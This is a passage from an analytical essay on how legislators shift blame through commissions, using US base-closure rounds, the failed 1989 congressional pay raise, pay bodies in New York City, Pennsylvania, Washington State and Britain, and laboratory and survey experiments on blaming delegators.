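If every member votes, a resolution rejecting a closure list needs 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate to pass, but 290 and 67 to survive a veto. The closures could therefore go ahead with the support of the president and either 146 representatives or 34 senators. The veto made it safer to vote against a list as a favor to a colleague, since the closures would probably have gone ahead even if the resolution passed.

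In practice, no resolution came near the lower bar. The Congressional Research Service records one floor vote in each of the five rounds:

| Closure list | Chamber and year of vote | Votes to reject the list | Votes to let it stand |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1988 | House, 1989 | 43 | 381 |
| 1991 | House, 1991 | 60 | 364 |
| 1993 | Senate, 1993 | 12 | 83 |
| 1995 | House, 1995 | 75 | 343 |
| 2005 | House, 2005 | 85 | 324 |

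In 1995, 418 representatives voted, and Tejeda's side got 75 votes, which was 135 short of a simple majority and 204 short of two-thirds. Both chambers had to pass a resolution, so a defeat in one settled the matter, and the Senate voted only once in five rounds. This helped senators, who are more likely than representatives to have a base on the list because they represent whole states.

### Few losers and many spared

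The votes were lopsided partly because each round hurt few districts. In *A Statistical Analysis of the House of Representatives Vote on Base Closures*, Schwalbe counts 24 of the 435 districts as having lost a major base in 1991 and 22 in 1995. The count leaves out a few facilities that Congress classed as major, but even if each had been in a different district, the affected districts would have made up only about 6 percent of the House.

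More members protested than you would expect from these figures, because the harm from a base closure, though concentrated, reaches well beyond the district that contains the base. Even if every representative who lost a major base in 1995 voted to reject the list, at least 53 of the 75 votes came from other districts. One was from Tejeda, whose district did not contain Kelly but was home to many of its workers. Other members had smaller facilities on the list or wanted to support their state, and 24 Californians voted for the resolution.

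The losses also fell unevenly between the parties in 1991, when 17 of the 24 districts had Democratic representatives. This revived the old suspicion that the administration was choosing its opponents' bases. The split was much closer in 1995, at 12 Democratic districts and 10 Republican. For the 2005 round, Beaulier, Hall and Lynch's *The Impact of Political Factors on Military Base Closures* finds no evidence of political influence on the choices. Such findings matter because a member can defend an unpopular list more easily if constituents believe the commission treated everyone alike.

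### Did members who lost a base suffer at the polls?

Congress scheduled the commissions to keep closures away from elections. The first commission reported on December 29, 1988, just after an election. Those created by the 1990 law met only in odd-numbered years, when there are no regular congressional elections, and the 2005 round also took place in an odd year. After the vote in September 1995, House members had 14 months until the next election.

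Job losses could be delayed, because the department had six years to complete the closures. Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire, the first to close under the new system, shut in the spring of 1991, more than two years after appearing on the list. Arnold's theory predicts that such a delay makes a loss harder to trace. But Schwalbe doubts that the delay helped much, since a community is unlikely to forget the loss of a major base within a year or two.

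The limited evidence available gives little indication that closures hurt members in elections. Schwalbe quotes David Sorenson of the Air War College, who found no sign that a closure had caused the defeat of any senator or representative. Schwalbe counted 41 representatives who won re-election after losing a base and 10 who did not. At least one of the 10, Edward Madigan of Illinois, had resigned to become secretary of agriculture.

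A return rate of 80 percent means little without the rate for similar members who kept their bases. Schwalbe also breaks the results down by how members voted on the lists, but those figures add up to 81 members instead of 51, so they can't show whether a protest vote helped.

These members might also have survived for other reasons. David Hadwiger's 1993 dissertation, which Schwalbe summarizes, found that most of the closures fell in districts where voter registration already favored the incumbent. Challengers who looked into the issue found that voters did not care much about it. The damage was also often milder than people had feared. By 2001, nearly three-quarters of 62 communities that had been through a major closure had unemployment below the national average.

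Isolating the commission's effect would require comparing these members with others whose bases closed after an open vote in Congress. No such group exists from the years just before the commissions, because Congress had long been deadlocked over closures. The commissions may have protected members, but safe seats, energetic protests and quick local recoveries would explain the record equally well.

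One campaign suggests that the protection was incomplete. In 2004 Republican John Thune narrowly defeated Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, in South Dakota. A full-page newspaper advertisement for Thune argued that he would have influence with the Republicans who would choose most of the next commission, and that a vote for Daschle might be a vote to close Ellsworth Air Force Base. Roll Call's *First the BRAC List, Then the Recriminations* (2005) describes how Democrats used the advertisement against Thune when the next closure list came out. Nobody can say whether the advertisement changed any votes, but it shows that a candidate can link an opponent to a closure through the appointment of commissioners, without pointing to any vote on the list.

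### When the blame reached the president

The president was more exposed to blame than members of Congress, because no list could take effect without his approval. In 1995 the commission put Bill Clinton in a difficult position by adding McClellan and Kelly, two bases that each housed one of the Air Force's five large maintenance depots, to the closures the Defense Department had proposed. The Air Force had wanted to keep all five depots and shrink them, but the commission concluded the country needed fewer.

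Mayer puts the expected losses at about 11,000 civilian jobs at McClellan and 12,000 at Kelly, more than at any other bases in the first four rounds. California and Texas were both important states in the coming presidential election. California's two senators urged Clinton to reject the commission's recommendations. But Clinton, like Congress, had to accept or reject the whole list, so he could save the two depots only by giving up the $19.3 billion that the commission expected the list to save over 20 years.

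The administration sought to accept the list and still keep most of the jobs through "privatization in place". The two bases would officially close, but private contractors would take over the maintenance work in the same buildings. The Air Force had done something similar at a smaller center in Ohio after the 1993 round. Clinton approved the list on July 13, 1995, and warned Congress not to obstruct the plan.

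Many members were furious. If the work stayed where it was, the Air Force would still have too many half-empty depots, the problem the closures were meant to solve. Saxby Chambliss of Georgia accused Clinton of trying to save votes as well as jobs. Floyd Spence, chairman of the House committee responsible for the military, said that presidential politics had been "paramount" in the White House's handling of the list. Some of the anger was self-interested. The commission had wanted to move the work to the remaining depots in Utah, Oklahoma and Georgia, and representatives of all three states attacked Clinton's plan in the debate.

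Clinton therefore risked blame from voters in Sacramento and San Antonio if the jobs disappeared, while much of Congress blamed him for trying to keep them. But Robert Matsui of Sacramento thanked him on the House floor, and less than three weeks before the 1996 election Clinton told workers at Kelly that the base would keep its jobs for five more years. His behavior is good evidence that he expected voters to hold him responsible, but it doesn't show whether they would have, because he acted before most of the jobs could disappear.

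Both depots had closed by 2001, but the dispute damaged the commission system. Congress refused to authorize new rounds in 1997, 1998 and 1999, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Base Closure Flap* names bitterness over Clinton's plan as a major reason. Mayer adds that the bases that were easiest to close were already gone, and that budget surpluses had made the savings seem less urgent. Congress allowed the 2005 round but has authorized none since. After refusing requests in 2012 and 2013, it barred the Pentagon from planning another round, according to Roll Call's *It's Never Easy to Close Military Bases* (2014).

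### Shifting blame or solving a collective dilemma?

David Schoenbrod, a law professor, argues that Congress delegates to escape responsibility. Mayer reports that Schoenbrod's *Power without Responsibility* raises only a mild objection to the base commissions, that they are a way to shift blame. *Delegation and Democracy* (Schoenbrod 1999) makes the broader argument that representative government works only if elected members take personal responsibility for the main decisions. Henry Gonzalez of San Antonio made much the same complaint in the 1995 debate, calling the commission a sham and an evasion of Congress's constitutional duty.

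Mayer puts more weight on the collective dilemma. Delegating let members agree on the goal before they knew whose bases would close. Mayer compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing how they will fare. The all-or-nothing package stopped members from reopening the bargain once they knew which bases would close.

Mayer accepts that delegation also has the practical benefit of shifting blame, so both explanations can be true. It is harder to tell how much each contributed, but some details of the record help.

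Several members whose districts or states lost out in 1995 voted to let the list stand. Sander Levin of Michigan thought the Army had badly underestimated the cost of closing a tank plant in his district, but said the country could not afford to keep bases it didn't need. George Gekas of Pennsylvania said it would be unseemly to turn against the process because his district had lost out. Joel Hefley of Colorado opposed the closure of an Army medical center in his state but urged the House to accept the list. If these members had cared only about avoiding blame, they should have voted to reject the list, since a protest vote would have done them no harm. This favors Mayer's explanation, although a few members' votes cannot show what moved the majority.

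The results also suggest that the commissions did more than shift blame. The five rounds closed 121 major bases, according to *The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment*, after a decade in which the Defense Department had closed none. The department once expected the first four rounds to save about $57 billion over 20 years. Environmental cleanup later cost more than planned, and the savings arrived more slowly, but few people disputed that the country had too many bases.

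Other parts of the design are easier to explain as ways to avoid blame. Congress could have solved the dilemma by keeping the unamendable package and requiring a vote to approve it. The 343 representatives who let the 1995 list stand would have been more than enough to pass it, if they had also been willing to vote for approval. Congress instead let the closures proceed without a vote to approve them, which spared senators from taking a side in four of the five rounds. Congress may have done this partly to prevent delay, but that cannot explain why it kept the later commissions out of election years.

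Congress insisted on a commission independent of the Pentagon because members wanted protection from the administration as well as from their voters. Neither of the earlier explanations accounts for this independence. If members had wanted only a scapegoat, the secretary of defense would have served just as well, and had done so before 1977. A secretary with the power to close bases could also have broken the deadlock.

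## Why have pay commissions protected legislators less well?

In 1967, two decades before the first base-closure commission, Congress created a commission for another decision its members dreaded, setting their own pay. Until then, Congress had passed a separate law whenever members wanted a raise. The Constitution requires a law to set their salaries, so they can never avoid the issue entirely.

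### The commission of 1967

The Commission on Executive, Legislative, and Judicial Salaries was supposed to meet every four years. It recommended salaries for members of Congress, judges and other senior officials to the president, who sent Congress his own recommendations (Dwyer 2004, *Salaries of Members of Congress*). Under the original law, the president's recommendations took effect after 30 days unless either chamber rejected them or Congress set different salaries.

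In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by the votes of its chambers alone. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. The salary commission that met in 1984 therefore advised putting off any raise until Congress had a lawful way to reject one. In December 1985 Congress adopted the rule that applied in 1989, under which the president's recommendations would take effect unless Congress enacted a joint resolution against them within 30 days.

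The new rule worked well for members the first time they used it. In January 1987 President Reagan recommended raising their pay by 15.6 percent, from $77,400 to $89,500. The Senate voted against the raise on January 29. The House did so on February 4, a few hours after the midnight deadline, so members received the raise even though both chambers had rejected it. Opponents sued, arguing that the 30 days should have started a day later, but they lost in two courts and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

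Congress received raises through the commission in 1969, 1977 and 1987. On three other occasions it did not.

### How the 1989 raise collapsed

In December 1988 the commission proposed raising members' pay from $89,500 to $135,000. It also urged Congress to ban honorariums, the fees that interest groups paid members for speeches and articles. Representatives could keep up to $26,850 a year in such fees and senators up to $35,800. With both changes, a representative earning the maximum in fees would have gained $18,650 a year, and a senator $9,700. But the raise would take effect automatically, while the ban needed a separate law.

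The commission had a reasonable case for raising pay. Reagan noted in his letter to Congress (Reagan Library, 1989) that senior officials' salaries had lost about 35 percent of their value since 1969. Even a salary of $135,000 would have left members of Congress slightly below their 1969 pay after inflation.

Critics attacked the procedure as well as the money. The consumer activist Ralph Nader called the proposal "the biggest salary grab in U.S. history", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel's Proposal of 50% Pay Hikes Stirs Protests*. David Keating of the National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, said the scheme "was designed to fool the voters and enrich the Congress". In a Gallup poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), 82 percent of respondents opposed the raise even if Congress also banned honorariums, and 15 percent favored it.

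House Speaker Jim Wright would not endorse the raise in public. He privately promised members that he would delay any vote until after the deadline, midnight on February 7, according to a timeline in the Los Angeles Times' *Pay Raise Plan Doomed by Leadership, Tactics*. By February 1 a survey showed 62 percent of the House against the raise. Wright then planned to let it take effect and, two days after the deadline, hold a vote on cutting it to 30 percent and banning honorariums. This would have let members vote to reduce their own pay and still have salaries about $27,000 higher than before.

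The Senate rejected the raise on February 2 by 95 to 5. On February 6, House members who wanted a direct vote defeated a motion to adjourn by 238 to 88, so Wright could no longer delay a vote until the raise took effect. The next day the House rejected the raise by 380 to 48, and the Senate rejected it again by 94 to 6. President George H. W. Bush had called the raise "overdue", but he signed the resolution rejecting it hours before the new salaries were due to start.

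Members who wanted the raise blamed Wright for giving it too little support. They also blamed Nader, the news media and talk radio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pay Hike Killed in Decisive Votes*. Vic Fazio, who had led the fight for the raise, expected the public to call members "gutless cowards" for giving in. Hardly anybody seems to have blamed the commissioners. Newspaper interviews cannot measure how much voters blamed their own representatives, but the final votes show how much members feared being blamed.

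### Why the disapproval rule failed

A disapproval rule normally hides a member's part in an unpopular decision by letting it take effect without a vote. But voters could blame members for the 1989 pay raise without one. Unlike a base-closure list, which gives members nothing, the raise would have given each of them another $45,500 a year. Every member could have tried to stop it, so doing nothing looked like accepting the money.

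The commission may even have made matters worse. The Los Angeles Times reported that critics recognized it as a way to avoid accountability and used this to stir up more resentment. In Fox and Jordan's model of delegation, a legislator escapes suspicion only if voters can imagine a good reason for handing the decision over, which helps explain the reaction. Congress had a good reason, since nobody should set their own salary, but it kept the power to reject the raise, so members were still deciding their own pay, only less openly.

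The public was also far more united over the pay raise than it is over base closures, which don't affect most districts. Eighty-two percent of the country opposed the raise, so few if any members can have represented a district that wanted it.

This made a protest vote, normally harmless, risky for members who wanted the raise. In 1989 every member had a reason to vote no in protest, but the raise would fail if nearly all of them did. Supporters of the raise told the Los Angeles Times that many of its public opponents secretly wanted it to survive the House vote. The House voted in time that year, unlike in 1987, when missing the deadline had let members vote no and still collect the money.

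Legislators could keep the raise only by avoiding a vote on it, and a few determined opponents could make that very difficult. Fazio complained that the members who demand a vote on pay are almost always those who intend to vote against the raise. Once their demand became public, even a vote to adjourn was in effect a vote on pay. A presidential veto, which helps protect a base-closure list, would not have saved the raise either, because both chambers rejected the raise by far more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

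The defeat has other explanations. The proposed increase was very large because its supporters hoped a single raise would avoid a fight every year. John Palmer, a dean at Syracuse University, said he would have proposed several smaller raises "through the front door". But size alone does not explain the defeat, because the commission procedure had raised members' pay by 42 percent in 1969, from $30,000 to $42,500. Wright's plan to avoid a vote, public concern about the budget deficit and lingering anger over the Iran-Contra scandal may all have contributed.

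### What Congress did instead

Nine months later, Congress openly passed much of the raise. The Ethics Reform Act of November 1989 restored two annual raises that members had denied themselves, which took their pay to $96,600 in February 1990. It also gave representatives another 25 percent from January 1991, in return for giving up honorariums. With that month's annual adjustment, their pay came to about $125,000. Less than two years after rejecting the commission's proposed increase, they had obtained more than three-quarters of it. Senators took a smaller raise at first and caught up through a separate law in 1991.

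In February, Palmer had recommended this approach of a straightforward vote on pay, tied to limits on honorariums. The larger part of the raise took effect only after the 1990 election, so voters could first remove the people who had voted for it. The success of the 1989 law is some evidence that an open vote can work better than a commission when legislators are the ones who benefit. But it is only one case, and the public may simply have been paying less attention by November.

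The same law replaced the old commission with a Citizens' Commission on Public Service and Compensation, which would have protected members much less. Its proposals would again have gone through the president, but each chamber would have had to approve them in a recorded vote, and no raise could have taken effect until after the next House election. The commission was due to meet first in 1993, but Congress canceled its funding before then, and it has never met.

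The 1989 law set routine raises by formula. Each January, members' pay rises by half a percentage point less than private-sector wages have risen, up to a limit of 5 percent. Since 1994, the raise also cannot exceed the increase in basic pay for ordinary federal employees. It takes effect without a vote unless Congress passes a law to block it.

This worked fairly well for almost two decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Salaries of Members of Congress* (2025) lists 19 annual adjustments due from 1991 to 2009, of which members accepted 13. They have blocked every one since. The formula did not change in 2009, so it cannot explain why members stopped accepting the raises. The country was in a deep recession when this run of refusals began, and members have evidently not considered any later year a good time to resume the raises.

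Even in the good years, the formula did not keep pay out of politics. Dwyer describes a House vote in September 2003 on the rules for debating a spending bill that did not mention members' pay. By voting 240 to 173 to close off changes to the rules, the House prevented anyone from offering an amendment to stop the next raise. Some newspapers reported this as a vote to accept the raise, although a few members had wanted to change the rules for unrelated reasons. Others reported that members had voted themselves a 4.1 percent raise, but that was the increase for ordinary federal employees, and members were due 2.2 percent.

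Members now use some of the same procedural devices to refuse raises. A companion report, also called *Salaries of Members of Congress* (2025), explains that the pay freeze usually goes into a much larger bill, without a separate vote. Between 2009 and the end of 2024, inflation reduced the value of members' pay by about 32 percent. Without the freezes since 2009, they would have earned about $221,600 in 2025 instead of $174,000. In December 2024, the first draft of a bill to fund the government would have allowed members a raise of up to $3,000. A replacement introduced two days later kept the freeze.

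Members can at least advertise that they refused a raise. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 Legislative Branch Bill Summary* (2025) lists the pay freeze first among its "Key Takeaways", ahead of $3.5 billion for running the House and Senate.

Another freeze on members' pay is likely in 2027. A House committee approved one in May 2026, after Representative Steny Hoyer of Maryland withdrew an amendment to remove it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). President Trump also plans to freeze the pay of civilian federal employees in 2027, which Hoyer opposes in *Congress Needs to Step Up to Ensure Affordability for Our Federal Employees* (2026). Unless basic federal pay rises, members cannot receive a raise even if they drop their own freeze.

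### The lawsuit over the blocked raises

Hoyer and several other current and former members are suing to recover the lost money. They rely on the 27th Amendment, which prevents any law "varying" the pay of members of Congress from taking effect until after the next House election. The amendment is best known for stopping members from giving themselves an immediate raise, but the plaintiffs argue that it also stops them from taking one away.

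An earlier court had ruled that the automatic adjustments do not violate the amendment, because Congress voted for all of them in advance when it adopted the formula in 1989. In May 2026 Judge Eric Bruggink of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims added that a law blocking an adjustment does vary members' pay, according to Roll Call's *Judge weighs in on lawmaker cost-of-living case* (2026). On this reading, if Congress passed a law in December 2025 to stop a raise due in January 2026, the law could not stop the raise until after the House election of November 2026, and members would be owed the money in the meantime. Bruggink did not decide exactly when an election "intervenes" between a law and its effect.

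One of the plaintiffs, former representative Rodney Davis of Illinois, claims he was underpaid by $563,800, according to Roll Call's *Judge allows Rep. Crawford, former members to sue over pay freeze* (2024). After the May ruling, Hoyer told a House committee that members of both parties had been asking for 17 years, "Can't we fix this". If so, many members want a raise they are unwilling to vote for, and a court could give them one without a vote in Congress.

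But a lawsuit doesn't protect members from blame either. In the 2024 opinion that let the case go ahead, Bruggink wrote that an unsympathetic observer might call their predicament "of Congress' own making". The National Taxpayers Union's *Lawmakers Should Drop Back Pay Lawsuit to Protect Taxpayers* puts the cost of the claims since 2018 at $69 million and predicts that people will see politicians trying to enrich themselves. The group also supports a bill to abolish the automatic adjustments. Its opposition shows that the lawsuit is easy to criticize, but doesn't measure what voters think.

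### Who gets the last word on pay?

Some other governments have given their pay commissions more power than Congress gave its own, and some have given theirs less. A commission's power affects how well it protects legislators, because those who can stop a raise may be blamed for accepting it.

| Place | How legislators' pay is set | Can legislators stop a raise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | A commission advises and the council votes | Yes, and a raise needs their approval | 18.2 percent, July 2026 |
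| Pennsylvania | A formula follows consumer prices | Only by changing the law | 4.2 percent, December 2026 |
| Washington State | A citizens' commission decides | No | 2 percent in 2027 and again in 2028 (proposed) |
| Britain | An independent authority decides | Only by changing the law | 10 percent, 2015 |

New York City's pay commission only advises, so the council had to vote openly for its first raise in ten years. The city is supposed to appoint a commission every four years, but it appointed none between 2015 and 2026, according to the New York City Council's *Council also passes legislation to provide workforce stabilization payments for school paraprofessionals* (2026). The 2026 commission recommended an 18.2 percent raise to make up for inflation from 2021 through 2025. On July 16 the council voted 42 to 6 to raise its members' pay from $148,500 to $175,500.

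A commission recommended the New York City Council's raise, but this did not hide the council's responsibility for it. *NYC Council gives itself an 18.2% raise* (Daly, 2026) treated the raise as the council's own decision from the headline onward. Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, who abstained from the vote, both said they would refuse the money. According to I Love the Upper West Side's *‘I Will Not Accept a Pay Raise’*, Mamdani explained that no voter had ever told him the mayor earned too little. Both evidently saw some risk in accepting the raise despite the commission's recommendation.

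The advice may still have helped the council members who voted yes. Citizens Union (2026), a group that monitors the city's government, praised them for reaching the decision through "a rigorous, public process". Donaldson (2026) reports in *Good government groups back 18% pay raise for City Council, elected officials* that other watchdogs also supported the raise but did not want future ones to be automatic. An advisory commission can help legislators by giving them a respectable reason for a public vote. However, the watchdogs' reactions cannot show whether ordinary New Yorkers were equally forgiving.

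In Pennsylvania, a formula raised legislators' pay to $118,351 on December 1, 2026, without any vote that year. On Arnold's theory, this should have made the raise hard to trace to any one legislator. But people interviewed by a reporter on the main street of Ephrata, a small town, still complained about the legislators. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Public* (2026) quotes a shop owner who could not see what legislators had done to deserve the money, and a barber who objected to the raise being automatic. Eric Epstein, who runs a watchdog group, called the automatic increase "horrifying" because it had nothing to do with merit. A few interviews on one street are weak evidence of opinion across the state, but they do show that some people will blame legislators for a raise without asking how they voted.

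Washington State has gone furthest in taking pay decisions away from the officials being paid. Voters created its salary commission in 1987, and elected officials cannot change its decisions. Its 17 unpaid members include a resident of each congressional district and representatives of business, labor and higher education. In October 2026 they proposed freezing the governor's pay and giving legislators, who earn $72,494, 2 percent raises in each of the next two years, according to OPB's *Citizen panel rejects pay hike for Washington governor* (2026). The commission will make its final decision after a hearing in February 2027.

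Washington's legislators can truthfully say that they neither chose the raise nor could stop it. The commission also seems to prevent some anger by limiting raises at sensitive times. It had raised the governor's pay by 14 percent over two years in the previous round, but this time several commissioners pointed out that the governor had offered state workers no general raise. Seven of the 15 commissioners present voted to freeze legislators' pay as well, but they needed nine votes. The report gives no evidence of whom the public blames, so it is only a reasonable guess that this design protects legislators best.

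Britain's Parliament created the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority in 2009, after a scandal over members' expenses, and the authority has set their pay since 2011. In 2015 it raised their salaries from £67,060 to £74,000, while the government was limiting most public-sector raises to 1 percent. The leaders of the three main parties had spoken out against the plan, and some members promised to give the extra money to charity. In 2020 the authority dropped a planned raise after criticism during the pandemic. The politicians' reactions, like Mamdani's refusal, suggest that they expected blame for a raise they had not chosen, but don't show how much blame voters assigned.

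The British and Pennsylvanian cases both suggest that legislators can be blamed for their pay even when they don't vote on it. They still receive the money, and anyone can ask them to refuse it. When a local military base closes, the area's representative has no comparable payment to refuse.

### How a few cents can cause so much anger

The 1989 raise would have cost the average American very little. Lloyd Cutler, the commission's chairman, estimated that the whole package, including raises for judges and other officials, would cost about $128 million in its first year, or about 52 cents for each of the country's 247 million people. The raises for the 535 members of Congress would have come to about $24 million, or 10 cents per person.

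Costs this small and widely spread normally attract little attention, while the people who benefit fight hard to keep their gains. Pay was different because voters were reacting to what politicians would gain, not to their own loss. Only 20 percent of those in the Gallup poll knew what members of Congress earned, and 56 percent could not name any figure. But anybody could understand that politicians were about to receive an extra $45,500 a year, more than the average family's 1987 income of $30,200, and that they hoped to do it without a vote.

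Legislators were right to worry about raises, because a mild grievance shared by nearly everyone can lose a member more votes than a severe one blamed mostly on a commission. Suppose that 82 percent of constituents object to a raise, that only 3 percent of those would change their vote over it, and that 90 percent of the blame reaches the member. By the simple formula for expected vote loss, the member loses 0.82 × 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.022, or 2.2 votes in every 100. In the earlier invented example, a decision hurt 20 percent of constituents ten times as badly, but the member lost only 1.8 votes in every 100 because a commission took most of the blame.

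Almost every pay raise is both easy to understand and self-serving, so it is harder to tell which of these was the main reason people objected. Base closures are just as easy to understand and do far more damage to the people they affect, but members of Congress do not profit from them, and commissions got five lists of closures through. This suggests that self-interest mattered a great deal. But closures also hurt far fewer districts, so the lack of a united public against them may also explain why they went through.

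## Do voters really blame the delegator less?

The history of base closures and pay raises doesn't allow a clean comparison between a commission's decision and the same decision made openly, but experiments can. Researchers randomly assign people to see someone either make a decision or delegate it, and keep everything else the same. Participants often blame a delegator less than someone who decides directly, but the difference varies widely. Delegation removes more than two-thirds of the blame in the best-known laboratory game, but only about a twentieth in a survey about an English council.

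### A game with a price on blame

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, paid students in Zurich to play a game in groups of four, each with a decider, a delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points to divide, and each point was worth about $2.40. The decider could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave the decider and the delegate 9 points each and the receivers 1 point each. The decider could also pass the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it.

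One randomly chosen receiver could then pay 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the other players, in any combination. Bartling and Fischbacher used these deductions to measure blame. Punishing somebody cost money and earned nothing, so a receiver had no selfish reason to do it.

When the decider chose the unfair split directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from the decider and 0.75 from the delegate. When the decider delegated and the delegate chose the same split, receivers took 1.31 points from the decider and 3.96 from the delegate. Delegating therefore cut the decider's punishment for the same outcome by 69 percent. After a fair split, the decider lost only 0.19 points for choosing it directly and 0.24 for leaving the choice to the delegate.

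Some blame stayed with the decider. A decider who delegated lost more (1.31 points) than a delegate did when the decider chose unfairly (0.75). Bartling and Fischbacher point out that the decider, unlike the delegate, could have guaranteed a fair split but gave up the chance.

Deciders seem to have understood that delegating would protect them. When receivers could not punish anyone, only 17 percent of deciders delegated, and most chose the unfair split themselves. When receivers could punish, 56 percent delegated. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning deciders an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. The option to delegate did not leave receivers noticeably worse off. When punishment was possible, groups ended up with a fair split 61 percent of the time if the decider could delegate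 and 63 percent if not.

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign responsibility according to how much each choice raised the probability of the bad result. In their main game, 17 percent of deciders chose the unfair split and another 22 percent delegated to someone who then chose it, so the chance of an unfair result was 39 percent at the start. Delegating raised it to 40 percent, and a delegate who chose the unfair split raised it to 100. By this measure, receivers who guessed these figures correctly should have held the decider responsible for 1 of the 61 percentage points, or about 2 percent of the total. The decider actually received 25 percent of the two players' combined punishment. The measure predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal results or bad intentions, but receivers blamed delegators more than it implies.

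By this reasoning, a commission protects legislators best when its choices are hard to predict. When Congress created the base-closure commissions, it made it almost certain that some bases would close, but it had a much smaller effect on the chance that any particular base would close. A worker at the Charleston shipyard could reasonably blame Congress for deciding to close bases and the commission for choosing the shipyard.

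### Dice and repeated rounds

Bartling and Fischbacher also tried three variations of the game. The table shows the average number of points that players lost when the result was unfair.

| Version of the game | Decider who chose it directly | Decider who delegated | Delegate who chose it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main game | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die replaces the delegate | 4.64 | 2.98 | – |
| Decider cannot choose the unfair split | – | 1.53 | 2.85 |
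| Ten rounds with changing groups | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 |

The die was a computer program that chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time, as often as the human delegates had. Leaving the decision to it reduced the decider's punishment by 36 percent, about half the reduction from leaving it to a person. Like the die, the formulas that set legislators' pay leave people with nobody else to blame, though they are not random. This may help explain why some Pennsylvanians complained about their legislators when a formula raised the legislators' pay.

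In another version, the decider could either choose the fair split or delegate, so only the delegate could choose an unfair split. Congress was in a similar position in the 1980s, when it could not agree to close bases itself. Receivers punished deciders slightly more than in the main game, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The receivers continued to punish mainly the delegate over ten rounds, though voters might be expected to see through the trick after a few elections. The deciders learned to take advantage of how the receivers assigned blame, and the share who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

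The game probably overstates how well delegating would protect a legislator. Its receivers could punish the delegate, but voters cannot remove a commissioner and may punish the legislator instead. An experiment by Coffman (2011), which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, partly answers this objection. A player who could have shared $10 with a recipient instead took money from an intermediary, who then had less to share. An observer who could punish only the first player still punished that player less than one who had kept the money directly.

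The delegate in Bartling and Fischbacher's game also gained 4 points from choosing the unfair split, so receivers had good reason to resent the delegate. Members of a base-closure commission gain nothing from closing a base, so a community that loses one may be less inclined to blame them.

### Intermediaries with no real power

Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, tested whether delegation still reduces blame when the delegate cannot prevent a bad result. Their intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits, so a decider who delegated had already ruled out a fair one. These deciders still received less punishment, and earned more, than deciders who chose an unfair split themselves. The powerless intermediary received more punishment than it did when the decider chose directly.

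The intermediary did not receive this extra punishment if they could only start a random draw between the two splits. People seem to blame whoever they see making a choice, even if none of the options would have been fair. A base-closure commission has far more freedom than this intermediary, but it too exists mainly to choose which communities suffer a loss.

In all these games, researchers measured punishment and only inferred blame, but people may dislike an unequal split without thinking that anybody did wrong. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability* (Hill, 2015) therefore measured blame directly, and also found that people could escape it by acting through powerless intermediaries. *Discounting Accountability*, Stephanopoulos's draft review of research on how voters hold politicians responsible, reports that participants blamed Congress less when it delegated to an agency than when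 it legislated itself.

### Damaged streets in Normaltown

Researchers have found much smaller effects when they ask about something closer to everyday government. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) showed 1,000 people in England photographs of dangerously damaged streets. The participants imagined living in Normaltown, where elected politicians used taxes to pay for street maintenance. On average, they rated the streets below 9 out of 100.

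James and colleagues then randomly divided the participants into four groups of 250 and told each group something different about who managed the work. They asked participants how much the local politicians were to blame, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

| What participants read | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---:|
| Nothing about who managed the work | 75.4 |
| Politicians managed it | 80.6 |
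| Managers of a council unit ran it | 76.4 |
| A private company ran it | 77.9 |

Delegating the work to a council unit reduced blame by 4.2 points compared with politicians managing it themselves, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 7.8 points. Delegating to a private company reduced blame by 2.7 points, which could have been chance. James and colleagues suggest that the English distrust private firms in public services. In a poll they cite, 40 percent were concerned about companies' involvement, compared with 27 percent for charities and voluntary organizations. But the effects of the two kinds of delegation did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that a council unit protects politicians better than a company does.

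*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (2025) repeated the experiment with 3,600 participants across the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, contracting the work to a private company reduced blame. The effects were generally weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea, as the researchers had expected on cultural grounds. Together, the two studies suggest that delegation reduces blame, but it remains unclear which kind of delegate reduces it most.

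Under the simple formula for expected vote loss, the benefit of delegating depends heavily on which experiment is the better guide. In the invented example, a member who voted openly for a decision received 90 percent of the blame and lost 5.4 votes in every 100. That loss would fall to 1.7 if a commission reduced blame as much as Bartling and Fischbacher's human delegate did, but only to 5.1 if it reduced blame as much as the Normaltown council unit did. The local officials Dynes and Fox surveyed expected something in between, since they thought delegation would halve a losing voter's displeasure. Neither punishment points nor blame scores translate directly into votes, so these figures only illustrate the range.

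There are good reasons to expect a commission to deflect blame better than the Normaltown unit did. The participants read that the politicians funded the streets and had chosen who would manage them, and politicians normally control a unit of their own council. A base-closure commission was independent, and it made the unpopular decision itself instead of carrying out a service that politicians had promised. But the Normaltown participants were ordinary adults judging a familiar kind of failure, so they were more like voters than students sharing out points are.

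### Evidence that delegation changes little

Miller and Reeves (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, tested reactions to commissions directly. In four survey experiments on a range of issues, people approved about equally of a president who handed a decision to a commission and one who acted alone. It did not matter whether the commission helped write a policy or carry it out. People also did not think a commission's policies would be more effective, which casts some doubt on the argument that commissions make unpopular decisions more credible.

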